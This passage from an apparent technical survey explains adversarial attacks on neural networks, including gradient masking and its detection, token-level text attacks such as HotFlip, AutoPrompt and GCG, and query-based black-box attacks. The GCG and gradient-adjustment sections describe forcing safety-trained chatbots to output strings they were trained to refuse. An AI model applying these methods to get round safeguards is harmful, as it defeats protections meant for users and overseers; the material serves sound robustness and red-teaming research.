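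*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by requiring the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around *x*.

All four results are about fully connected networks, in which every unit receives signals from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers are often convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a one-step result for random convolutional networks. The table lists the main assumptions.

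| | Networks | Condition on layer widths | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Relu, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many tiny steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, relu or smooth | Less than exponential in *n*; for relu, also at least about *n* log² *n* | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Relu, fixed depth | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
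| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers, nearly any activation function | No upper limit | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation functions, fixed depth | Widths must not grow much from layer to layer | One step |

These theorems apply only to random networks. Such a network has not learned to classify anything, so an "adversarial input" here is a nearby input for which the output has the opposite sign. Training fits the weights to data, which could make ordinary scores much larger or the gradient less steady. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear in the same sense.

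Evidence on trained networks is limited. Montanari and Wu mention a 2022 proof that trained two-layer relu networks are vulnerable, but it requires the number of training examples to be at most about √*n*. That is 28 images for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, while the standard training set has 60,000. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with images scaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial input within a few units of the original. The agreement with their theorem is rough but encouraging, since the theorem's scale is one unit and these networks did not meet its condition on widths.

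### Fragile features in the data

The linearity argument takes the weights as given. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tried to explain where the vulnerable weights come from. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, and write the two possible labels as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

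$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the searcher has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that ordinary photographs contain many features that help a classifier predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier learns these fragile features along with the others. An adversarial input works by reversing the fragile ones.

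They tested this with photographs whose labels look wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a new label at random and used PGD to make a small change that led a standard classifier to give that label. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but be labelled "cat", both in the data and by the classifier. They then trained a new classifier on only these images and their new labels, and tested it on normal images. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The small changes must therefore have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs.

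A random new label might still correlate slightly with visible features of the image, because the search could have altered those a little too. To control for this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which they replaced each label with the next one in a fixed order. Any classifier that learned from the visible features would then get normal images wrong, but the new classifier still scored 43.7% on them.

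In the opposite experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by a classifier that already resisted attacks. A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial inputs, kept 21.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced a standard classifier to zero. Changing only the training images made a large difference, though full adversarial training did much better, at 70.9%.

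### Do the two accounts conflict?

They mostly answer different questions, and a small change to the earlier example shows how they fit together. Suppose the 10,000 inputs are pixel values, measured from their overall average, and all the weights are 0.01. Each pixel is 0.005 above average in images of class A and 0.005 below in class B. Each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so nobody could see the difference between the classes. The score is about 0.5 for class A and −0.5 for class B, and its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the classifier makes about one mistake in 3.5 million images.

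The weighted sum is now a fragile feature. If a searcher lowers every pixel by 0.01, the score of a class A image falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier mislabels such images as reliably as it used to label them correctly. The tiny changes add up because the score is linear, but the data explains why training produced these weights and why the ordinary score is small enough to overturn. If the classes differed from the average by 0.05 per pixel, the scores would be 5 and −5, and the same step would in practice change no answers.

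Montanari and Wu also say that fragile features are compatible with approximate linearity. The disagreement is about which is the main cause. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it was linearity, and hoped that better training methods would make less linear models practical. Ilyas and colleagues consider linearity insufficient, because some adversarial inputs lie where the straight-line approximation fails and because less linear classifiers have not been more robust. Their rebuilt training images are a stronger argument, because the vulnerability changed while the kind of network and the training method stayed the same.

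But fragile features can't be the whole explanation either, because one gradient step also flips the answers of the random networks in the theorems, which were never trained on any data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge other causes, and cite adversarial inputs that Preetum Nakkiran built so that a new classifier could learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Both accounts probably explain part of the problem, and how much each explains in a given trained model has to be measured.

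### Flat, shattered and random gradients

Both accounts assume that the gradient correctly describes the model near the input. Under gradient masking, it doesn't. Suppose a developer makes the 10,000-input model round every input to the nearest multiple of 0.01. Changing each input by 0.01 in the right direction still moves the score by 1.0. But changes too small to alter the rounded inputs no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. A gradient search would never leave its starting point, even though the adversarial input is as close as before.

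Very large logits can also shrink the gradient towards zero, as they did under defensive distillation. Croce and Hein showed the same effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all entries of the gradient were zero, and PGD found few adversarial inputs. When they divided all the logits by a positive constant, which cannot change the predicted class, PGD found far more.

Gradients can be zero even when nobody intended a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data, because the computer often rounded their confidence to exactly 100%. A modified version of Croce and Hein's loss solved the problem.

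*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist an attacker with white-box access, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design spoiled the gradient an attacker would use. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits on input changes that the defenders had set.

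The researchers sorted the causes into three kinds and had a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as with the rounding step. The searcher runs the forward pass as it is, but in the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one that gives similar values. For rounding, it is enough to pretend that the step returns its input unchanged. The gradient of the 10,000-input model is then the list of weights again.
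- **Random gradients** come from defences that alter the image or the network at random for every query. The gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. The searcher averages the gradient over many draws, which gives an estimate of the gradient of the average loss.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as running an image through a generative model many times before classifying it. The searcher can again use a simpler backward pass, or search over a different set of variables in which the long computation has no effect.

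For four of the defences, the table compares accuracy in the defenders' own strongest tests with accuracy under the new attacks. The rows use different images and limits, so they should not be compared with each other.

| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Defenders' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
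| Rebuilding the image from patches or after dropping pixels | Shattered and random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had considered averaging over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Thermometer encoding was meant to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial inputs, but it mostly broke the gradient. Without additional adversarial training, the encoded classifier was no more robust than a standard one.

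The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with a similar one from a generative model. The attack worked on 45% of images. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

### Detecting a misleading gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Each is a result that should not occur if the gradient search is working:

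1. A single step does better than many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
2. A search without gradients, or with a stand-in model's gradients, does better than one with the target's own. The second searcher has strictly more information and should not do worse.
3. With no limit on the change, the search still fails on some images. It could have replaced the whole image with one from another class.
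4. Trying 100,000 or more random changes finds adversarial inputs that the gradient search missed. In the 10,000-input example, random changes were 100 times less effective.
5. A much larger limit doesn't raise the success rate, even though it allows every change that the smaller one did.

The second sign was already in the thermometer designers' own results. Their best classifier, which they had also trained on adversarial inputs, kept 80% accuracy when they attacked it with white-box access. Adversarial inputs made for a different model lowered its accuracy to 67%.

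A related check replaces the defence's gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried this on a defence that compresses an image before classifying it, and the attack did about as well with noise as with the gradient. The gradient evidently carried almost no useful information, so the defence's apparent robustness came from masking.

The second sign is also why AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a search that uses no gradients and gets 5,000 queries per image. A single fault in the gradient could defeat the other three searches in the package. AutoAttack counts the classifier as right on an image only if all four searches fail, so a masked gradient inflates the accuracy figure less. If Square Attack succeeds where the other three failed, the tester knows that something is wrong with the gradient.

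Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD was usually stronger than ordinary PGD. It did worse on some classifiers, mainly those where PGD worked best with steps of 2ε, and they attributed these cases to gradient masking. A step of that length spans the entire allowed range of a pixel, so it can jump over regions where the gradient is misleading.

Any of these warning signs shows that the gradient search has failed somewhere, but the gradient may still mislead when none appears, as Athalye and colleagues themselves cautioned. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. The problem persists with defences that clean images using a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Auto-ART* reports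 that earlier evaluations of these defences computed the gradient incorrectly, and it finds no single procedure that deals with masking in every setting.

A failed gradient search is not evidence that no adversarial input exists. One successful input shows that a model is vulnerable, but showing that it is safe requires a mathematical proof that no search could succeed. When there is no such proof, Athalye and colleagues recommend testing a defence with attacks designed specifically for it by someone who knows exactly how it works.

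Relying on a weak search can also make a model less robust. The thermometer encoding designers used their own search to generate adversarial inputs for training, and the resulting classifier kept 80% accuracy against that search. It kept only 30% against the attack by Athalye and colleagues, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%.

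## Using gradients when the input is text

A gradient search moves in small steps, which text doesn't allow. A model stores each token as its position in the vocabulary list. If "perfect" is entry 3,000, entry 3,001 could be any other token, so adding a little to the number means nothing.

The backward pass gives a gradient for the token's embedding instead. A sign step would slightly change the 768 numbers that represent "perfect" in BERT, but the result would almost certainly not be the embedding of any token. Text input can only select from the about 30,000 embeddings in BERT's table. The searcher therefore has to replace one embedding with another from the table, and the distance between the two sets the size of the change.

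Anyone with the weights can bypass the embedding table and feed altered embeddings, called a soft prompt, straight into the first layer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the best-known gradient search for text, mentions that adversarial soft prompts are fairly easy to find, even for chatbots with safety training. But soft prompts usually don't match any sequence of tokens, so they can't be entered into public chatbots, which accept only text. Gradient search works well on embeddings, and much of the difficulty with text comes from having to end up with real tokens.

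### Estimating the effect of one replacement

Let *e* be the embedding of the current token at some position, *e*′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and *g* the gradient of the loss at *e*. The straight-line approximation behind the sign step also works here, with *e*′ − *e* as the change:

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx g \cdot (e' - e)$$

The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change in the corresponding entry of the embedding, then adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the replacement is predicted to lower the loss.

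Testing every single-token replacement in the five-word review would take about 150,000 forward passes. Instead, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient at all five positions, and 150,000 dot products then give an estimate for every replacement. Together, those dot products take less arithmetic than one forward pass.

Many papers write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table picks out the token's embedding:

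$$e = \sum_v h_v e_v$$

where *h*ᵥ is the entry for token *v* and *e*ᵥ is that token's embedding. If the searcher treats the entries as if they could take any value, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_v} = g \cdot e_v$$

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this ranks the candidates in the same order as the first formula. The two differ only by *g* · *e*, which is the same for every candidate at a given position. It varies between positions, so anyone comparing a new first word with a new fourth word has to subtract it.

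The searcher can keep the approximation accurate for an image by choosing a small ε, but swapping one text token for another requires a step across the whole distance between them. The approximation can be inaccurate if the loss curves over that distance.

### A worked example

Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers and that the loss is

$$L = e_1^2 + e_2$$

The current token has the embedding (1, 0), so the loss is 1 and the gradient is (2, 1). There are three possible replacements:

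| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | −4 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A ranks first by the estimate, although moving there leaves the loss unchanged. On the way from (1, 0) to A, the loss falls until *e*₁ reaches 0 and then rises again, which a linear estimate can't capture. For this loss, the estimate's error is the square of the change in *e*₁, so doubling the change quadruples the error. The error is 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

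A searcher who trusts the ranking moves to A. The gradient there is (−2, 1), and the best estimate is −4.5, for C. At C, the best estimate is −3.5, for A. The search alternates between A and C and never tries B, which has the lowest loss. A searcher who runs a forward pass on each of the top two candidates picks B at the first step.

A and B lie in the same direction from the current token, and A's estimate is twice B's only because A is twice as far away. Xu and colleagues consider this a general weakness of the formula. The dot product depends on both how well a replacement lines up with the downhill direction and how far it is from the current token, so a distant token that lines up badly can outrank a closer one that lines up well.

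### HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to attack a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. In a story about the 100th birthday of the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

HotFlip ranks changes by the estimate alone. To make several changes, it uses beam search, keeping a fixed number of the most promising partly edited texts at each stage and computing a new gradient for each. Testing every change exactly would multiply the number of queries by the number of characters in the story times the size of the alphabet, or 14,000 for a story of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

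The search could change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. The changes barely affected the accuracy of paid annotators, whose median was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

Finding adversarial inputs by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked a film-review classifier, allowing a replacement only if it had a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they found just 41 adversarial inputs, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. The constraints explain much of this low rate, since few words have a replacement that meets them.

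HotFlip also used its altered stories to train a more robust classifier, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training with small changes to the embeddings, which correspond to no real text, reduced it only to 87.4%. The comparison somewhat favours training on the altered stories, because the test used the same kind of change as those stories.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) adapted the search that Wallace and colleagues had used to find universal triggers, and added the exact check. They used it to test whether adding the right words would let a language model judge film reviews without extra training, rather than to make a model fail.

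AutoPrompt picks one of the added tokens and uses the estimate to list the *k* most promising replacements for it. It then runs a forward pass with each and keeps the best. For the film reviews, Shin and colleagues tried *k* = 10 and *k* = 100. The best addition for the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was". AutoPrompt also chose which words counted as a positive or negative answer, and some of the gain may have come from that choice.

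Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, is the method that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced. The searcher chooses a string that the model should output, and the loss is the negative log-probability of that string. Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current text.
2. At every position that the search may edit, use the gradient to list the *k* tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
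3. Draw a batch of single-token replacements at random from these lists.
4. Run a forward pass on each of the resulting texts and continue with the one that has the lowest loss.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements, then chooses among them with forward passes. In the original experiments, the search could edit 20 positions and the models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there were 640,000 possible replacements per step. GCG used the gradient to shortlist *k* = 256 replacements for each position, or 5,120 in total, and tested a batch of 512 with forward passes. Over 500 steps, that comes to about 256,000 forward passes but only 500 backward passes, so computing the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic.

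AutoPrompt differs from GCG only in that it picks one position before testing any replacements, so all 512 forward passes go to that position, while GCG spreads them over all 20. The paper that introduced GCG compared the two on 100 strings that chatbots had learned in safety training not to write, counting a search as successful only if the model reproduced the string exactly. With the same number of forward passes, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 3% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG succeeded on 88% and 57%. This is probably because most positions have no replacement that helps much at any given step, so AutoPrompt often wastes all 512 passes on one such position.

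### Searching between tokens

Other methods, called continuous relaxations, search freely among embeddings and convert the result to real tokens afterward. They can use ordinary gradient descent without testing hundreds of candidates at every step, but the result may be much worse after the conversion.

In the two-number example, gradient descent from (1, 0), with steps of 0.1 times the gradient, reaches about (0.01, −2) after 20 steps. The loss there is about −2, far below that of any token. But the nearest token is C, whose loss of 0.5 is higher than B's loss of 0.

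A soft prompt's nearest tokens may have little to do with what the prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) argues that for any task and any text, even text unrelated to the task, there is a soft prompt that performs the task well and whose nearest tokens spell out that text.

Moving to the nearest token after every step doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, the first step leads to (0.8, −0.1). The nearest token is still the original one at (1, 0), so the search returns there and repeats the same step forever. A larger step could reach a different token, but then the result depends heavily on the step size.

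Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with a method called PEZ. It keeps a continuous copy of the prompt and never rounds it during the search. At each step, PEZ finds the real tokens nearest to the copy, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the copy. Small updates to the copy add up until a different token is nearest.

In the example, the copy moves to (0.8, −0.1), then (0.6, −0.2), then (0.4, −0.3). B is now the nearest token, so PEZ has found the best token in three steps without testing any other candidate. Two steps later, the copy is at (0.4, −0.5) and the nearest token is C, which is worse. Anyone using PEZ should therefore keep the best text found during the search.

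Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with soft prompts on two harmless classification tasks, using the language model GPT-2 Large. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No added prompt | Text found by PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| News topics, four training examples per topic | 58.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% |

PEZ achieved about three fifths of the soft prompt's improvement on film reviews and nearly three quarters of it on news. A better search method might not close the gap, because a soft prompt can take values that no text can produce.

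Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, proposed a relaxation called GBDA, which searches over probabilities instead of embeddings. For every position, it stores one adjustable number θ per token in the vocabulary and turns these numbers into weights:

$$\pi_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + u_j)/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\theta_v + u_v)/T)}$$

Here *u* is random noise, drawn again each time, and *T* is a temperature. The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by π. Gradient descent can adjust the θ values because the weights change smoothly with them. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the input is close to real text. For example, suppose there are only two tokens, and θ + *u* is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The weights are 73% and 27% at *T* = 1, but the first token gets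 over 99.99% at *T* = 0.1.

A mixture can still have a lower loss than any of the tokens in it. In the two-number example, an equal mixture of A and C has the embedding (0, −0.25) and a loss of −0.25. Drawing a real token from this mixture gives either A, with a loss of 1, or C, with a loss of 0.5. Guo and colleagues warn that the real texts drawn at the end can fail even when the search has reached a low loss. They therefore draw up to a set number of texts and run the classifier on each until one succeeds.

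GBDA cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% and a film-review classifier's from 93.0% to 3.0%. The method also penalised text that was unnatural or strayed too far from the original meaning. Both penalties are smooth functions of the weights, so the same gradient search can include them.

In the GCG paper's comparison, however, neither GBDA nor PEZ made either chatbot produce any of the 100 target strings, even though each search ran from 16 starting points at once. This is probably because the task is harder than fooling a classifier. Many texts can make a classifier choose a wrong label, and GBDA can aim well past the decision boundary, so the attack still works if converting back to tokens weakens it slightly. To make a chatbot produce a fixed string, the text has to make each token of the string the most likely next one, and the strings averaged 16 tokens.

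### How accurate the estimate is in real models

GCG needs to consider more than one candidate at each step because the gradient doesn't predict the effect of a replacement exactly. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how inaccurate these predictions are in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

Their searches had a harmless purpose, which was to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model. They took the features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a layer's hidden activations into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once. One such feature responds to text about magnets. People usually find out what a feature responds to by running the model on a large collection of text, and a search could replace this. The researchers chose 486 features from six of the model's 26 layers, including common and rare features,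 both narrow and broad.

To test the gradient, they took 50 of these features and replayed the GCG searches that had ended best and worst for each. At each stage they drew 64 new replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded which ones increased the feature's activation. A token near the top of this ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total increase in activation.

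The gradient is still useful. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so all 1,024 ranks are within the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements from the whole vocabulary instead, they found more improvements among tokens that the gradient ranked highly. The gradient evidently helps to identify a promising group of tokens but is poor at ranking the tokens within that group. This suits GCG, which draws candidates at random from its shortlist and uses forward passes to choose among them.

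The researchers also tried replacements to which the language model assigned high probability at that point in the text. Many of the replacements that helped were at the top of the gradient's ranking, but a second cluster was at the very bottom. The tokens in this second cluster were mostly punctuation and formatting marks, which a search that relies on the gradient would almost never try.

Cardoso and colleagues then compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients. BEAST builds a text one token at a time, taking likely next tokens from the model and keeping the versions that activate the feature most. GCG reached the higher activation for 56.4% of the 486 features. It was clearly ahead in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. This may be because the gradient for a late feature has to pass through more layers, which gives the straight-line estimate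 more chances to go wrong, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't limit the amount of computation, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did in their benchmark.

GCG and BEAST often failed on different features. ADAPT, the researchers' own method, starts with a beam search and then alternates between replacements based on the gradient and replacements based on the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%.

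GCG's results also depend on chance. When the researchers ran it three times from the same starting text on a set of mostly difficult features, the best and worst runs typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation that ordinary text had produced.

### Correcting the estimate

Some researchers have tried to make the estimate more accurate so that the search needs fewer forward passes. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) borrowed an idea from attacks that use a stand-in model. A stand-in's gradient only approximates the target's, and researchers who attack image classifiers had found ways to adjust it. Li and colleagues argued that the gradient at the current token likewise only approximates the effect of replacing that token, so similar adjustments might help.

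The adjustment they tried first makes use of how a transformer is built. Each block in it adds something to the numbers it receives:

$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$$

where *R*ₘ is either an attention step or a small network that processes each position separately. The gradient therefore flows back along two routes, one through *R*ₘ and one straight past it. Li and colleagues halved the part that comes through *R*ₘ in every block and left the forward pass as it was. The result is no longer the true gradient of the loss.

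The adjusted gradient worked better than the true one. GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, output the exact target string in 54% of cases with the true gradient and 72% with the adjusted one. When Li and colleagues weakened the other route instead, the rate fell to 0%.

The researchers found two likely reasons. First, the two parts of the gradient pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks, so they partly cancelled. Second, most of the effect of replacing a token seems to travel through the direct route. When the researchers changed a random token in the prompt and fed the altered values into one route at a time, altering the direct route changed the loss much more.

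The 54% and 72% figures come from runs that tested only 20 candidates per step, so a better shortlist mattered more than it would in standard GCG. The table also includes results with GCG's default of 512 candidates and results for three other models. For Phi-3-mini, the smaller set had 160 candidates.

| Model | 512 candidates, ordinary gradient | Smaller set, ordinary gradient | Smaller set, adjusted gradient |
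|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60% | 54% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58% | 37% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95% | 73% | 93% |
| Phi-3-mini | 70% | 60% | 75% |

The adjustment helped on all four models, but on two of them the default search with the ordinary gradient still did better. The adjustment mainly saved time. A search on Llama-2-7B-Chat took about 3 minutes with 20 candidates and 85 minutes with 512. More forward passes can make up for a poor estimate, so a better estimate lets a search use fewer of them. A second adjustment, which changes the gradient at a single token inside the network, raised the success rate on that model to 87% with about the same amount of compute.

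Another approach uses the gradient unchanged but considers only replacements close to the current token, where the linear approximation should be most accurate. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this to look for glitch tokens, such as the well-known "SolidGoldMagikarp", which a model cannot repeat correctly when asked to. A model's next-token predictions tend to be very uncertain when it should repeat such a token, so GlitchMiner searches for tokens that maximize that uncertainty.

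The search method takes the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current token's and uses the gradient to estimate the uncertainty for each. It tests the eight most promising with forward passes and moves to the best one. On average over ten language models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it tested were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for the best earlier method. It found far fewer when it wasn't limited to nearby tokens, and it generally did worse with larger neighbourhoods too.

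Wu and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of the estimate at short distances. But glitch tokens also tend to have embeddings close to one another, as earlier work on detecting them had found. Once a search has found one, it therefore makes sense to look nearby even if the estimate is no more accurate there. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Considering only tokens close to the current one can also rule out the best replacement. In the two-number example, C is 0.5 away from the current token, B is 1 away and A is 2 away. A distance limit of 1 excludes the misleading candidate A, so the estimate alone is enough to choose B. A limit of 0.5 leaves only C, which gives half the improvement that B would.

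## Searching with output scores instead of gradients

Scores let a searcher build on failed attempts. In the five-word film review, trying every pair of replacements with only labels would take about nine billion queries. With scores, the searcher can test all 150,000 single replacements, keep the one that lowers the probability of "positive" most, and then test the 120,000 replacements at the other four positions, for a total of 270,000 queries. This method, called hill climbing, repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it if the score improves. It can miss a pair of words that only work together, because neither looks promising on its own.

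### Estimating a gradient from scores

Changing one input number at a time, as in the two-input example, is called the finite-difference method:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \delta e_i) - L(x)}{\delta}$$

Here *e*ᵢ is a list with a 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere, and δ is a small step. A full gradient of Inception v3 takes 268,204 queries, so twenty steps of PGD would need 5.4 million, or about $12,900 at $2.40 per thousand queries.

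*ZOO* (2017) was the first attack on neural networks to combine finite differences with a gradient search. Its results were comparable to those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, but it used a large number of queries, even though it had several ways to avoid estimating full gradients. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) put the number at hundreds of thousands for a classifier of ImageNet photographs.

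The step δ has to be small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, but large enough to change the score detectably. In the earlier model with 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01, changing one input by 0.01 changes the score by 0.0001. If a service rounds its scores to three decimal places, the searcher will usually see no change.

Changing every input at once gives a stronger signal. If the searcher moves each input up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.01, which is visible after rounding. For any list of changes *v*, such a test measures

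$$\frac{L(x + \delta v) - L(x)}{\delta} \approx v \cdot \nabla L$$

Each test returns a single number that depends on the whole gradient, so the searcher has to combine several tests to learn anything about individual inputs. Most methods that replaced plain finite differences use such tests.

### How much of the gradient a search needs

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate the gradient has to be to fool a classifier. They computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the entries and set the other signs at random. A single step of 0.05 per pixel value in the direction of these signs still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

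In the 10,000-input model, for example, the 2,000 correct signs all push the score the same way, so a step of 0.01 moves it by 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.2. The 8,000 random signs mostly cancel out, adding or subtracting about 0.009. The step therefore keeps about a fifth of the full effect of 1.0, or about 20 times the effect of a completely random change. About 60% of the signs are correct, since half of the random ones are right by chance.

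The limit of 0.05 was also large. In a linear model, a step of 0.05 that is a fifth as effective per unit of size as a perfect step changes the score as much as a perfect step of 0.01. Carlini and Wagner needed perfect sign steps of only 0.004 on average to make Inception v3 give some wrong label.

Some entries of the gradient matter more than others. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment on classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs. One step fooled each classifier on about 70% of images when the signs were correct for the 30% of entries furthest from zero.

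SignHunter looks only for the sign of each component of the gradient and ignores the sizes. It starts with a random guess at all the signs and tries flipping them in groups. It first flips all of them, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if the score improves.

Suppose an input has four numbers and the loss changes at rates of 2, 1, −1 and −3 as they rise. Raising all four equally changes the loss at a rate of −1. Lowering all four gives a rate of +1, so the searcher rejects that flip. Lowering the first two and raising the others gives −7, the best possible result. The searcher has found all four signs with four queries, three for the tests and one for the score of the original input, while finite differences would take five.

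Finding every gradient sign for a large input still takes many queries. Even if each query returned the exact number of wrong signs, a searcher would need at least *n*/log₂(*n* + 1) queries to be sure of finding all *n* signs. For Inception v3, that is about 14,900 queries. But a search rarely needs every sign, and SignHunter fooled a standard digit classifier with 12 queries on average.

### Natural evolution strategies

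Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is a general optimisation method that estimates a gradient from random directions. Ilyas and colleagues used it for the score-based search in their comparison of three levels of access. To raise the probability *P* of a wanted label, the searcher does the following:

1. Draw a random direction *u*, with one number from a bell curve for each input number.
2. Query the model at *x* + σ*u* and at *x* − σ*u*, where σ is a small step.
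3. Subtract the second probability from the first and multiply *u* by the difference. A direction that raises the probability keeps its sign, and one that lowers it gets reversed.
4. Repeat this for *k* directions, add up the results and divide by 2*k*σ.
5. Use the estimate in place of the gradient for one step of PGD, then start again from the new image.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2k\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

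The two-input model from earlier, whose gradient at (0.9, 0.5) is (1, −3), shows how this works. With the direction (1, 1) and a step of 0.01, the score is 0.38 at (0.91, 0.51) and 0.42 at (0.89, 0.49). The slope is therefore −0.04/0.02 = −2, and the direction contributes (−2, −2), which has the wrong sign for *x*₁. The direction (1, −1) has a slope of 4 and contributes (4, −4). The average of the two contributions is (1, −3), the exact gradient. With directions drawn from a bell curve, the average only approaches the gradient as the number of directions grows.

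The searcher queries on both sides because subtracting one score from the other removes whatever they have in common. If the searcher multiplied *u* by a single score of about 0.4, most of the result would come from the 0.4 rather than from the slope.

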